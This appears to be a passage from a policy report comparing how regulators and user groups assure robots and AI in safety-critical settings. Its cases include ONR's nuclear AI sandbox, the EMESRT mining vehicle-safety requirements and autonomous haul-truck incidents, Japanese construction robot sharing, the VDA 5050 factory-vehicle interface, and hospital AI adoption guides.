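The question "Is AI good enough to sort nuclear waste?" is too broad for a regulator to answer usefully. Once the partners knew about the gamma detector and the person reviewing the results, they could ask which errors would get past both. In some applications, other steps in the work would catch some of the AI's mistakes, so safety depended less on the model than it first seemed. ONR also says the more detailed examples produced fuller findings about assurance than the pilot did.

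The choice of cases may also affect what people conclude about regulation. In 2023 the two applications led to very different deep-dive topics, and ONR and the Environment Agency took this as a reason to prefer broad principles to detailed rules. In 2025–26 both use cases led to the same four topics: the AI's requirements, whether it meets them, monitoring and revalidation, and how people work with it. This is probably because all the models classified or measured things in images. Sites may therefore be able to agree on fairly detailed good practice for one type of AI, even if they can't for AI as a whole.

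ONR expects lessons from one application to speed up the next, although each new use needs its own assurance case. It also suggests that sites begin with strict controls, count the AI's errors in early operation, and relax controls that prove unnecessary. Sites would have to plan for this approach when they design the equipment, because it is hard to add a second check to a sorting line built without room for one.

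The sandbox revealed no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This result is modest because the partners had limited information and ONR did not approve any of the systems. During the pilot, the Civil Aviation Authority, which had run its own sandboxes for three years, told ONR to expect many applications to fail. None of the proposals in this pilot failed, perhaps because the partners chose them well, or because a short series of workshops is not a very demanding test.

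The project left out other applications, further technical topics and more of the supply chain because its schedule was tight. It also excluded generative AI, reinforcement learning and systems that continue to learn. The 2023 pilot is still more relevant to a robot arm that decides its own movements.

### Where assurance methods still fall short

ONR also commissioned research on AI from Adelard and released it in April 2026. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software.

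A trained model has no written specification covering every input, which makes testing less informative. If a conventional alarm is set to sound at 100 degrees, testers can try 99, 100 and 101, and infer the rest because they understand the code. A trained model may fail on inputs far from any boundary a tester would think to check, and it has too many possible inputs to test them all.

Good practice for updates remains unsettled. Retraining a model to correct one mistake can change its behaviour on every other input, so Adelard expects almost any change to the training to require complete revalidation. ONR's more flexible finding could still apply to changes outside the model, such as a new lamp, but Adelard warns that even these may make the old test data unsuitable.

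Two common safeguards are also less reliable than they seem. Some models attach a confidence score to each answer, but Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the probability that the answer is right, and advises against relying on them in operation. A human supervisor helps only if they can recognise a failure and act in time, and may otherwise serve mainly as someone to blame.

None of this rules out AI, because a site may be able to tolerate an unreliable component if other equipment limits its failures. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes starting with simpler and less critical uses:

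1. Systems with minimal direct effect on safety, such as those that predict when parts need maintenance.
2. Safety-related systems whose errors conventional guards and monitors can contain.
3. Systems that are hard to monitor, but whose failures have tolerable consequences.
4. Safety-critical systems under tight restrictions, where the benefits justify the risk.

A robot arm inside a sufficiently strong container would probably belong in the second group.

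Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems. It first drew up the route map in 2021 and judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the first of its three phases. It argues that, while strong international standards are lacking, industry will have to lead the work on guidelines for developing and using AI and build a consensus. This is a good argument for a users' consortium, whose members could try a guideline at several sites before offering it to a standards committee.

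ONR is somewhat more hopeful than its contractor. It reports signs that careful design of the whole system may let sites demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

### What happened after the sandbox

As follow-up, ONR planned to hold a public closing event by the end of June 2026, then brief the industry's heads of innovation and report to other safety regulators by the end of September. It also planned to produce a handbook on running sandboxes by the end of December and hold a review with the partners in early 2027.

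ONR was still finalising the handbook when it announced the findings in May, and it does not appear to have published the handbook or any account of the closing event since. This does not prove much, because the handbook is mainly for the regulators' own use and the event may have taken place without being reported. The 2027 review matters more, because it should show whether any of the applications is closer to being used.

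Evidence about the pilot's effects is also limited. Kotecha, Link and Stevens (2025) examined the £12 million funding round that supported the pilot and 23 other projects in *Evaluation of the Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Round 3)*. They found stronger collaboration between regulators and industry, but evidence of wider change was still developing. Their findings came from interviews and other qualitative research, so they can't show whether any workplace became safer.

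### Collaborative robots: when users do not know the rules

In June 2026 HSE announced that it would write guidance on collaborative robots, or cobots, which are designed to share a workspace with people in factories. It plans to write the guidance with Automate UK, a trade association, and the Manufacturing Technology Centre, a research organisation. HSE's *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026) describes the project as "co-designed with industry".

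In the nuclear cases, nobody yet knows what will count as good enough. For cobots, HSE and the British Automation and Robotics Association (BARA), part of Automate UK, both believe that the law already allows companies to use them safely. Andrew Curran, HSE's chief scientific adviser, told Automation Magazine that health and safety law is no barrier, but that fear of breaking it is limiting adoption. BARA's chair, Oliver Selby, called the current framework "sufficient and adequate". He thinks end users lack understanding and confidence, and that few know what the existing standards contain. The industry estimates that uncertainty about safety stalls 15 to 20 per cent of customers' enquiries about automation.

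If Selby is right, factories need explanations and worked examples more than new rules. HSE Network's *HSE Launches New Collaborative Robotics Safety Guidance* (2026) reports that the guidance will cover risk assessment, integration, operating procedures and training. But BARA represents an industry that gains when more companies buy robots, and the announcement names no end user as a partner. Some users may hesitate because they have noticed a real hazard. For example, a cobot may move with too little force to hurt a person it bumps into, but still injure them if it is fitted with a blade. HSE could find out why companies hesitate by asking those that abandoned their enquiries.

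The first stage was due in summer 2026, but HSE does not appear to have published it yet. The second will deal with robots that contain AI, including the use of synthetic testing. Existing standards will probably cover less of this, so HSE may need to develop new practice, much as ONR has.

### Who leads, and can the regulator stay independent?

ONR led the second nuclear sandbox from the start, since its June 2025 bid named both use cases several months before the launch meeting. It recruited partners through an open invitation on LinkedIn and a forum for heads of innovation, according to its response to a freedom of information request (ONR, 2026). Users had some influence on the subject. The bid mentions earlier interest from the NDA, Sellafield and Rolls-Royce, and Innovation News Network's *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* traces the proposal to discussions with industry. The companies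 also paid their own expenses. But ONR controlled the published conclusions, and it withheld cost breakdowns and details of the partner arrangements to protect commercial interests.

A regulator that helps companies develop a proposal may later have to judge it. ONR's main protection is to give any real application to an independent regulatory team that isn't bound by the sandbox's findings. If sandbox staff hint strongly at the eventual decision, that team may still find it awkward to disagree with colleagues who have spent months on the idea, but without any hint the sandbox won't do much to reduce the guesswork.

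ONR's stated aims add to the concern. The project set out to accelerate the use of AI, and ONR considers it a success that the partners explored more ambitious uses than the industry had first proposed. Encouraging such uses may be right where AI would take people out of danger, but a regulator that does so needs assessors who are free to reject the resulting proposals.

The sandboxes also draw on a small group of experts. Adelard wrote the mock cases for industry in 2023 and then advised ONR on assurance, while York contributed to both sandboxes and developed AMLAS. Their experience is valuable, but ideas can start to look like accepted practice because the same few people keep recommending them. A better test would be for sites to try the methods and publish the failures.

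ONR is considering other arrangements, partly because government grant competitions don't always fit the industry's timetable. Companies could pay for future sandboxes, or ONR could offer a shorter exercise that looks for fundamental flaws early. Industry could also run its own sandboxes and invite regulators to contribute on specific points, which would be the closest option to a consortium led by end users. RAICo could plausibly host these, since its members already share a test site and have hazardous work to do. This arrangement would make it easier for regulators to stay independent, and users could choose the problems and timing. But users might avoid the questions they least want regulators to hear, so it would be sensible to let regulators choose at least one topic.

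## How did mining companies agree on common requirements for vehicle safety systems?

Since 2006, mining companies have chosen safety problems to work on together through the Earth Moving Equipment Safety Round Table (EMESRT), with no regulator in charge. Unlike RAICo's members, these companies compete with one another, so they are a better test of whether rivals will cooperate. EMESRT first pressed manufacturers to design safer machines. It later wrote common requirements for systems that stop vehicles from hitting people, other vehicles and their surroundings.

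Vehicles are among the main dangers in mining. In 2021, the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), an association of large mining companies, recognised that transport and mobile equipment accounted for about 30 per cent of deaths at its member companies in an average year, according to Mining Weekly's *300-plus vehicle fleets assessed for cleaner, safer mine mobility in five regions*.

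### Why separate demands did not work

Before EMESRT, each company or mine told manufacturers exactly how it wanted a machine changed. Leveritt, the group's coordinator, explains in the 2009 paper *EMESRT* that manufacturers couldn't supply so many custom designs at a competitive price. They built to basic standards instead, and dealers altered the new machines to suit each mine, which delayed delivery. The alterations often worked poorly together, and other mines didn't benefit from them.

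Four companies with mines in Australia (AngloCoal, BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata Coal) began discussing a joint approach, and three more soon joined them. In late 2006 they started meeting manufacturers, including Caterpillar and Komatsu. The companies had concluded that manufacturers could design the best solutions if they understood the problems well enough. The mining companies would therefore describe the harm a design should prevent and let the manufacturer decide how to prevent it. For example, a mine that used to demand a particular ladder would now explain how people fell while climbing onto the machine.

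Mining companies also had a commercial reason to approach manufacturers together. Pazell (2023), in *Tyre and Rim Management*, explains that marketing departments control manufacturers' research spending, so persuading the engineers isn't enough. If many large customers describe the same problem, the marketing department has a business case for solving it.

EMESRT set out the problems in documents called design philosophies. It had 15 by 2009, on subjects such as fire, noise and collision avoidance, and had reorganised them into eight by 2023. Each one gives an objective, the outcome a design should achieve, and the risks the design should reduce. EMESRT and the University of Queensland also developed a method in which designers go through the tasks of operating and maintaining a machine and look for those risks in each task.

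The mining companies in EMESRT choose its projects through an advisory group, on which each company has one representative. Suppliers take part in the working groups. EMESRT doesn't approve products, share one manufacturer's confidential information with another, or require its members' sites to adopt a solution. Voluntary adoption makes agreement easier, but it also lets a company help write a requirement and then ignore it when buying trucks.

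EMESRT has had trouble keeping members. By 2009 Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan had left because of the financial crisis, though Rio Tinto kept close ties and *The EMESRT Approach to Equipment Design* (2010) lists it as a member again. A company that left could keep using EMESRT's design philosophies because EMESRT published them. Members presumably stay partly to influence what the documents contain and to have direct contact with manufacturers.

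Manufacturers responded fairly quickly. By 2009 Caterpillar, Hitachi and LeTourneau had used the design philosophies in concepts for new equipment, although Leveritt thought it was too soon to judge the effect on finished machines.

### The requirements document, PR-5A

A proximity detection system senses a person or vehicle nearby, then warns the driver or slows the machine. Mines often buy the system from a company other than the truck's manufacturer. The manufacturer controls the brakes, so the two companies have to cooperate before the system can apply them.

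EMESRT briefed both kinds of supplier separately, then brought them together to work on a common connection. Egan (2023) lists three such workshops in *Delivering Capable Vehicle Interaction Outcomes*. Tony Egan, of the mining company Glencore, led EMESRT's work on vehicle interactions, the industry's term for encounters between vehicles or between a vehicle and a person.

EMESRT first issued its performance requirements for vehicle safety systems, PR-5A, in 2015. They address four unwanted events: equipment hitting a person, other equipment or its surroundings, and equipment going out of control. According to AMSJ's *EMERST updates guidelines on minimising mining vehicle interactions*, the main change in the second version was that mining companies now defined what the systems had to do. Until then, Egan said, designers had supplied "what they thought the design should address".

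EMESRT wrote some of its requirements from the point of view of people at work. In one, the driver of a heavy vehicle wants a warning when they exceed the site's speed rules, particularly near a downhill ramp, so that they can slow down or change direction. In another, a manager wants to know who is breaking the speed rules. Suppliers can decide which sensor to use.

Each statement also lists the failure it addresses, such as a driver not knowing the correct speed, and the data that sites currently collect about it. In that example, EMESRT found that sites relied on drivers to notice their own speed and collected no data. People at a site who read this would see that they needed to record speeds as well as install an alarm, so that they could tell whether the alarm made any difference.

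### Nine layers of protection

EMESRT's nine-layer model dates from 2015. Layers 1 to 6 cover the site, its procedures and its drivers. Layer 7 helps a driver notice a danger, layer 8 warns them about it, and layer 9 takes control of the machine, for example by braking automatically.

A near miss shows how the layers work. Mining Monthly's *Failure to stick to hierarchy road rules almost results in collision* describes a light vehicle approaching an intersection on a mine's main haul road. A haul truck, a huge dump truck that carries ore and waste rock, turned right into its path. The light vehicle's driver had failed to slow down as the site's priority rules required. The table applies controls from the New South Wales (NSW) Resources Regulator's mining safety guidance, *Roads or other vehicle operating areas* (2025), to a similar encounter.

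| Layer | Timescale | Possible control at the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Site requirements | Years | Roads that meet at about 90 degrees, with clear lines of sight |
| 2. Vehicle segregation | Months | Separate roads for light and heavy vehicles |
| 3. Operating procedures | Weeks | Speed limits, give-way rules and radio calls |
| 4. Authority to operate | Days | Training and permission to drive in that area |
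| 5. Fitness to operate | One shift | Checks for fatigue, alcohol and drugs |
| 6. Operating compliance | Hours | Vehicle checks before driving, and monitoring of drivers |
| 7. Operator awareness | Minutes | Mirrors, cameras and live maps |
| 8. Operator advisory | Seconds | An alarm that tells the driver what to do |
| 9. Machine intervention | Milliseconds | Automatic slowing or braking |

Separate roads would have prevented the encounter. On a shared road, the give-way rule works only if both drivers know it, are alert and obey it. An alarm gives them another chance to avoid a collision, but it may sound too late.

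A hypothetical truck is travelling at 40 kilometres per hour. Its driver takes two seconds to react to an alarm, and the brakes then slow the truck by two metres per second every second. The truck needs about 53 metres to stop. Automatic brakes that respond in half a second would shorten this to 36 metres, but a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour would shorten it to 34 metres without automatic braking. If a wet road halved the braking force, the automatic system would need 67 metres to stop the truck from 40 kilometres per hour.

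A mining company therefore can't judge an automatic brake separately from the mine's speed limits and roads. Since 2019 EMESRT has advised sites to understand how well layers 1 to 7 work before they add layers 8 and 9. In *Haul truck safety research*, a presentation from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, Bickson (2022) likewise recommended a renewed focus on layers 1 to 6.

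Warning drivers early can produce false alarms. An alarm that sounds whenever another vehicle is within 53 metres will go off even when a driver is waiting correctly at the intersection, and truck drivers may learn to ignore it. A supplier can reduce false alarms by predicting each vehicle's path, but if a prediction is wrong, the driver may get no warning.

EMESRT's order has a weakness because layers 3 to 6 rely heavily on people following rules, while safety engineers generally prefer controls that work even when someone makes a mistake. A mine can nearly always find something to improve in its training or procedures, so it could keep putting off automatic braking while drivers remain at risk. A sensible site would set a date for deciding about layers 8 and 9, and until then measure how often its other controls fail.

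### Joint work with the mining council

ICMM launched its vehicle programme, Innovation for Cleaner Safer Vehicles, in October 2018. It brought together 27 mining companies and some of the best-known equipment suppliers, with support from their chief executives, according to Global Mining Review's *ICMM and vehicle manufacturers partner to develop cleaner and safer vehicles*. Global Mining Review's *ICMM provides update on initiative for cleaner, safer mining vehicles* reports that 19 manufacturers were taking part by November 2020.

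ICMM could raise the subject with chief executives, and EMESRT had the detailed requirements. Egan led EMESRT's vehicle project and co-chaired ICMM's working group. Together, the two organisations produced a framework that sites can use to assess how well they manage vehicle interactions, on a scale from basic legal compliance to controls that adapt as conditions change. EMESRT also set up an online library of tools and case studies.

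In February 2023 Egan presented a three-year plan for "leading sites" to try these resources and share what they learned. EMESRT's next steps included scenario storyboards and a guide to validating detection systems. A storyboard shows an encounter as a sequence of pictures. Drivers, truck designers and sensor suppliers can use it to agree when an alarm should sound before discussing which sensor to use.

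The programme's aim seems to have become less demanding. According to International Mining, the original aim was that by 2025 companies should be able to obtain collision avoidance technology "capable of eliminating vehicle related collisions". In Egan's 2023 presentation, the aim was to make available technology that "supports industry operational practices". A reasonably useful alarm could meet the second aim, but not the first. Neither version requires mines to install anything or to have fewer collisions. ICMM does not appear to have published a final assessment of whether it met the target.

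### How the products performed

Australian mining companies spent about ten years testing detection systems separately, usually one supplier at a time. In 2014 the major companies asked Simtars, a mining safety research centre in Queensland, to independently evaluate the systems available for underground coal mines. The coal industry's research programme, ACARP, paid for the tests, and the companies provided machines and a site (de Kock and Bennett, 2016). The companies still had no agreed way of testing every product.

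In March 2019, Mining Magazine's *Mining3 is working on a proximity detection systems (PDS) validation framework* (2019) reported that, according to the research organisation Mining3, mining companies and suppliers still had no consistent way to find out how well a system would work at a particular site. Mining3 was developing one with ACARP and EMESRT. Reviewers had approved a first draft, and field tests were next. Mining3's *Setting the standards for proximity detection systems* explains that the project would build on PR-5A and identify the conditions in which each type of sensor worked well or badly.

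In February 2023 the coal producer BMA presented plans to write its own user requirements and technical specifications for the Broadmeadow mine. Wyatt (2023) lists more than 300 test scenarios, with surface trials before underground ones. Some of this work is unavoidable, because a system that detects people well in an open pit may fail in a tunnel. But eight years after PR-5A, BMA was still doing much of the work that common requirements might have made unnecessary.

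EMESRT does not appear to have published results showing which products meet PR-5A, or whether products have improved since 2015. Jonathan Keyes of the firm Sedna told AMSJ that suppliers used PR-5A as a key reference for their designs. That shows the document has influence, but not that the suppliers' products meet its requirements. Because EMESRT doesn't approve products, an independent laboratory would have to publish the results. For each scenario, it should report missed dangers and false alarms separately.

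### How the work reached international standards

EMESRT supported an ISO standard that allows a detection system to communicate with a truck's brakes. Manufacturers had urged the group to join standards committees as early as 2009. The standard, ISO 21815, has three main parts. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2021) is the second, and deals with the connection itself:

1. The detection system and the truck establish a connection, and the system finds out which commands the truck can carry out.
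2. If the system detects a possible collision, it can tell the truck to slow down, stop or stay where it is.
3. The truck replies, and its own controls do the braking.

The standard lets the manufacturer keep direct control of the brakes and means the supplier doesn't have to design a new connection for every truck. Buyers still can't plug in any system they like, because the two companies have to agree on some details and may develop a different connection instead. An optional exchange of digital certificates can help a truck recognise a trusted device.

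The first part, published in 2022, covers general requirements and tests. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2020), a draft of that part, distinguishes unnecessary interventions from failures to act and includes examples of encounters between machines. The third part, published in August 2023, defines the risk areas around a machine moving forwards or backwards.

ISO's 2021 document describes the algorithms as not yet mature or well understood, and warns that current systems can't prevent collisions in every situation. The driver remains responsible for operating the machine safely. The standard covers only slowing and stopping, so the system won't steer around a light vehicle.

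Autonomous machines have a separate standard, ISO 17757. Egan lists support for ISO 21815 among EMESRT's projects, but not for ISO 17757. A mine where driverless trucks share roads with ordinary vehicles may therefore need both standards, and has to work out for itself how the two should interact.

### How the work reached regulators

The New South Wales guidance of July 2025 is the clearest example of a regulator adopting EMESRT's work. The Resources Regulator adapted the nine layers and ICMM's assessment framework for surface mines, after consulting a committee of industry bodies and trade unions. The regulator tells mines to assess their current practice, improve layers 1 to 7, and then decide whether they need layers 8 and 9.

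The regulator states that mines using all of EMESRT's resources and processes should satisfy the guidance. Mining companies have helped to define good practice, and a company that follows their method has a better idea of what an inspector will expect. Nuclear sites still have no such method for AI. Each mine must still control its own risks, and the regulator warns that following the guidance alone may not achieve everything EMESRT's full process can.

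The guidance excludes autonomous vehicles, which the regulator covered in a separate guideline in 2020, and underground mining, where legislators had acted sooner. De Kock and Bennett report that in 2015 South Africa and the United States introduced laws on the use of proximity detection in underground coal mines. Some demand for these systems therefore came from legislation rather than from agreement among users.

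### When there is no driver to warn

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and cites a forecast of more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. The real total has probably passed that. CiDi, a Chinese supplier, reported that it alone had shipped more than 1,900 autonomous mining trucks by the end of June 2026 (Cooper, 2026, *Autonomous mining's next challenge*). That is the company's own figure, and some of those trucks may not be in use.

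A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to hear an alarm, so it has to detect the danger and brake by itself. Automatic control, the last resort in an ordinary truck, is how a driverless truck normally operates. Open Autonomy, a supplier, argues that this changes how all nine layers relate to one another. But people still drive light vehicles, water trucks and bulldozers nearby, and incidents in Western Australia show that the other layers still matter.

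Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of incidents involving autonomous haul trucks, which the state's regulator received between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 incidents, the most common type, a vehicle with a driver entered the path reserved for an autonomous truck. Seven of these ended in a collision. In ten other incidents, trucks lost their grip on wet roads. The summaries don't give the hours the trucks worked, so they can't show how often such incidents happen or whether the rate is falling.

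In August 2014 an autonomous truck turned into the path of a water truck. Staff had added a turning loop to the control system without marking it on the ground or telling people what it was for. The water truck's driver had a screen showing the autonomous truck's route but didn't fully understand where that truck was going. The autonomous truck detected the other vehicle but, at about 40 kilometres per hour, couldn't stop in time. Better sensors might have helped, but a marked intersection and a proper procedure for changing routes would have helped too.

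The screens can also distract people. In a near miss in December 2014, the driver of a light vehicle was looking at a screen between the front seats, outside their normal field of view. It and the other vehicle stopped about four metres apart. A requirement that drivers have information about nearby trucks therefore also has to cover whether they can take it in while driving.

Each safeguard can look adequate on its own, but drivers may come to trust a truck's reliable brakes too much and take risks that depend on them. In 2018 a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres from an autonomous truck, which had braked to avoid it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver counted on the truck to stop. If the road had been slippery, the driver might have died.

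Fitness to operate becomes an issue in the control room. One controller described looking after about 25 trucks on average and planning their work. Another researcher saw controllers go without a break for up to six hours, and sometimes for a whole shift. A mine that checks its remaining drivers for fatigue could easily overlook the controllers, who now supervise most of the fleet. Controllers also can't see how wet a road is, so they rely on people in the pit to tell them when trucks should slow down.

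A system can be dangerous even when every part works as designed. In December 2019 two workers went to move a pair of autonomous trucks that had lost communication. The trucks had stopped but were not fully disabled. When someone deactivated the light vehicles nearby, the control system no longer held the trucks back, and both began to move. One worker was about to climb aboard and had to step out of the way. Designers could look for such hazards by analysing the trucks' decisions, as SACE does for robots.

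Mining companies could tackle the problem of software updates together. Mines work hard to test each update before installing it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed. EMESRT's members could agree on what information every manufacturer must provide, and share their test results for each version.

### Have collisions fallen?

The largest reported improvement was at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia, where the overall rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over four years in which the mine introduced autonomous trucks. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that safety continued to improve in later years. Rio Tinto has reported about a tenth as many near-collisions at sites with autonomous trucks as at sites with drivers.

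These figures are good evidence that automation can make haulage safer, even though it creates new hazards. They are weaker evidence of how much the trucks themselves contributed, because a mine that introduces autonomous trucks also changes its roads, access rules and training. The companies supplied the records, and not all incidents are collisions. The figures also don't measure EMESRT's effect, although BHP and Rio Tinto were both founding members.

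No published study appears to show that EMESRT caused a measured fall in collisions. Such a study would be hard to do, partly because the group succeeded in spreading its ideas. Companies outside EMESRT can use its documents, and suppliers sell the resulting products to anyone, so there is no clear group of unaffected mines to compare against.

The leading sites could still provide useful evidence by introducing a control at different times and recording collisions and near misses per million kilometres before and after each change. Sites that hadn't yet introduced it would serve as a comparison. Serious collisions are probably too rare at a few mines to give a quick answer, but near misses and vehicle entries into reserved lanes are more common. The sites would first have to agree on how to count these events, because a new detection system may record near misses that nobody noticed before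 and make a safer mine look more dangerous.

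## What have users of robots and AI in other sectors produced together?

Users in several other sectors have formed groups to share work on robots or AI. Japanese building contractors develop robots together, American hospitals share procedures for adopting AI, and American local governments ask their suppliers the same questions. German car makers helped write a common message format for driverless factory vehicles, but they share control of it with the companies that build the machines.

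### Building contractors that share robots

From the 1980s to the 2000s, Japanese contractors developed more than 160 types of robot but never used them continuously. The contractor Takenaka's research report *Application of Robots to the Construction Sites* (2021) describes how the company's engineers investigated why and decided to start by identifying a robot's users and their real needs.

Murakami writes in *Future of the construction industry* that because contractors developed their robots separately, workers had to learn a different set of controls for each contractor's machines. A robot that only one company used also had few chances to earn back its cost, so it stayed expensive. Someone who works on several contractors' sites might also confuse one machine's controls with another's, which would be a safety hazard.

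Two large contractors, Kajima and Takenaka, had been working on remote control of tower cranes, and a third, Shimizu, joined them in 2020, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Xây dựng (2021). Their partnership grew into the Construction RX Consortium, which started with 16 companies in September 2021. *Collaborative R&D and Mutual Utilization of Construction Robotics* (Tabai, 2024) reports that the consortium had 242 companies by December 2023. Only 29 were regular members, a status reserved for general contractors above a certain size that do their own research. The rest included insurers, trading companies and consultants.

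Because these contractors compete for work, their rule is to cooperate on tools that any of them could use and compete on what they build with those tools.

An executive committee chooses the subjects, and a subcommittee works on each one. Any member can join a subcommittee, and its participants then sign a contract that divides the tasks and costs. A company that doesn't want to pay can still take part by testing the equipment on its sites and reporting the results. This is a sensible way to deal with free-riding, because the developers get test results they need from companies that would otherwise contribute nothing.

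It also splits a large group into smaller ones, which Olson's theory suggests should find it easier to act. These groups aren't always very small, though. In March 2023, the subcommittee on delivering materials had 18 construction companies and 14 others.

That subcommittee's system works like this:

1. Staff book a delivery in an app, giving the material, destination and time.
2. Software plans a route using the digital model of the building.
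3. A robotic pallet truck takes the load to the construction lift.
4. The lift carries it to the right floor, where another robot unloads it and takes it to the work area.
5. The app records the delivery.

The pallet truck can carry a tonne at up to 60 metres per minute, a slow walking pace. It weighs 170 kilograms empty, so at top speed with a full load it has about as much kinetic energy as a 73-kilogram person running at four metres per second. It locates itself by comparing its laser scans with the building model, and drives around obstacles the model doesn't show.

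An unfinished building can differ from its model in more dangerous ways, and the model may show a solid floor where workers have left an opening for a pipe. A two-dimensional laser scanner checks only a flat slice of its surroundings, so it could miss the hole, and Tabai doesn't describe a safeguard against this. The contractors could usefully agree on one, since every site has temporary openings and the same truck is meant to work at all the sites.

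The subcommittee tested the system at a warehouse, a hospital and three office buildings in 2022 and 2023. The trials confirmed that it could deliver materials to the right place, but Tabai left the assessment of its effects for later. The system was still in trials in 2024, and the consortium does not appear to have published figures on its use since then.

Safety isn't among the consortium's main stated aims, which are cheaper and faster development, higher productivity and better working conditions. Robots that move heavy materials may well prevent lifting injuries, but there seem to be no published figures on that either. The general contractors lead the group, but Tabai explains that their "cooperating companies", apparently their subcontractors, are the ones that use the robots. It isn't clear how much say these companies have.

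### A common language for factory vehicles

Driverless vehicles carry parts around many factories. Running vehicles from different manufacturers side by side used to be "almost impossible", according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's page *VDA 5050*. If each make has its own control system, no single system has every vehicle's route. Two vehicles may then meet in a narrow aisle and wait for each other indefinitely.

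VDA 5050 is a common format for messages between mobile robots and fleet control, the software that directs them. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) is the latest version, 3.0.0. Fleet control sends each robot a route of points and the stretches between them, and releases one part of it at a time. The robot may drive as far as the last released point, and regularly reports its position and condition.

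Users only partly lead this work. The VDA, the German car industry's association, includes car makers and parts suppliers that use such vehicles. It developed the format with the VDMA, which represents machine builders, and the two associations hired a KIT institute to lead development. According to *VDA 5050 3.0.0 Is Here* (Kuehn, 2026), an article from the robotics company idealworks, the new version took three years, 32 workshops and a core team of 25. Both associations formally adopted it, so the car industry probably could not have issued it against the machine builders' wishes. Anyone may propose a change online.

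### What the interface does for safety, and what it leaves out

Version 3.0.0 includes zones, areas of the factory floor with their own rules. Several of them could help to keep people safe:

| Zone | Rule for the robot | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Stay out, or stop and report a critical error if already inside | Workers are repairing the floor |
| Speed limit | Slow down before entering | People often step out of a doorway |
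| Release | Enter only with permission from fleet control | A passage has room for one vehicle |
| Line-guided | Follow a set path | Workers expect robots to keep to a marked lane |

For these zones, a robot counts as inside as soon as any part of it or its load crosses the boundary. A robot carrying a long pipe is therefore inside a blocked zone even if only the pipe crosses the edge. If fleet control withdraws a robot's permission to use a release zone, fleet control must assume that the robot still has permission until the robot confirms the change. Otherwise, it might send a second robot into the same passage.

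VDA states that the document must not be used as a safety standard. It contains no safety requirements and no method for deciding which robot goes first. It also leaves out cybersecurity and doesn't divide responsibility among the factory, the robot maker and the other companies involved.

The first omission would matter if a supervisor closed an aisle because of a spill just as a robot lost its wireless connection. Under VDA 5050, a disconnected robot continues to its last released point. If that point is 20 metres away and the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, it will keep driving for about 13 seconds, possibly into the closed aisle. Fleet control could cut this to about three seconds by releasing only five metres at a time, but robots might then often have to stop and wait for the next release.

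A zone message can get lost even when the connection works, because the format uses a delivery setting that doesn't guarantee arrival. New zones have no effect until fleet control sends a second message to switch them on. Some robots can't process zones at all, though every robot has to report which zone types it supports. The factory therefore needs robots that detect people and stop by themselves, whatever messages they have received from fleet control.

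A mixed fleet can also create new hazards. Suppose one robot travelling at the speed limit can stop within half a metre, while a heavier one from another maker needs a metre and a half. Both comply with the limit, but a worker used to the lighter robot may step out too close to the heavier one. Somebody at the factory has to base the fleet's speed limit on the robot that needs the most distance to stop.

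VDA 5050 is free and voluntary. There appears to be no public count of the factories that use it and no study of its effect on accidents. Factories may also have trouble mixing old and new robots, because a major new version usually breaks compatibility with the previous one. The ISO standard that connects detection systems to mining trucks deals more directly with safety.

### Hospitals that share procedures

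The Health AI Partnership began in April 2022 with ten American healthcare organisations and four partners, according to *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*, from Duke University's health innovation institute (DIHI). The American Medical Association lists itself, Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the University of California at Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper among the participants. Most participants are healthcare organisations, so the group seems to be led mainly by users, although large teaching hospitals such as Duke also develop AI.

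The Health AI Partnership's main product is a set of guides to adopting AI. The partners interviewed hospital leaders and AI specialists, and discussed real cases in workshops. In May 2023 they published free guides organised around eight decisions, from identifying a problem to updating an AI product or taking it out of use (Healthcare Innovation, *Health AI Partnership Publishes Best-Practice Guides*, 2023). By 2025 there were 31 guides (Hasan, Prizant and colleagues, *Aligning AI principles and healthcare delivery organization best practices*, 2025).

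Hospitals can share a procedure more easily than a test result. Suppose an AI system warns nurses about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It catches 80 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of patients without sepsis. The table shows what would happen at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 10 |
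| Cases the system catches | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 30% | 7% |

Nurses at hospital B would soon learn that most alarms are false, and might start to ignore them. If hospital B had relied on hospital A's good experience, it would have been misled even though the software was identical and equally accurate. Both hospitals could follow the same guide, however, if it told them to count correct and false alarms on their own wards before relying on the system. (The 80 and 10 per cent might also change between hospitals, which is another reason to measure them.)

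The guides could help small hospitals most, since few of them can afford a team of AI specialists. The AMA's article quotes a figure of 7,000 hospitals in the United States, so most potential readers are outside the partnership. But nobody seems to have published a count of the hospitals that follow the guides, or evidence that patients there come to less harm. To find out whether the guides help, researchers could compare the errors that hospitals catch before and after they adopt the procedures.

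Healthcare Dive describes the better-known Coalition for Health AI as a network of more than 3,000 organisations, including technology startups and patient advocates as well as health systems. The coalition has produced a standard "model card" on which developers describe an AI model's intended use and risks. Having suppliers as members may make it easier to get the cards filled in, but it also means that the coalition isn't necessarily user-led, even though many hospitals belong to it.

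### Local governments that question suppliers together

In 2023, staff at the city of San José, California, asked companies how their products handled privacy and data, but the companies were reluctant to answer. Other public agencies had the same problem. About 50 of them met that November and formed the GovAI Coalition, according to its *Government AI Coalition* page.

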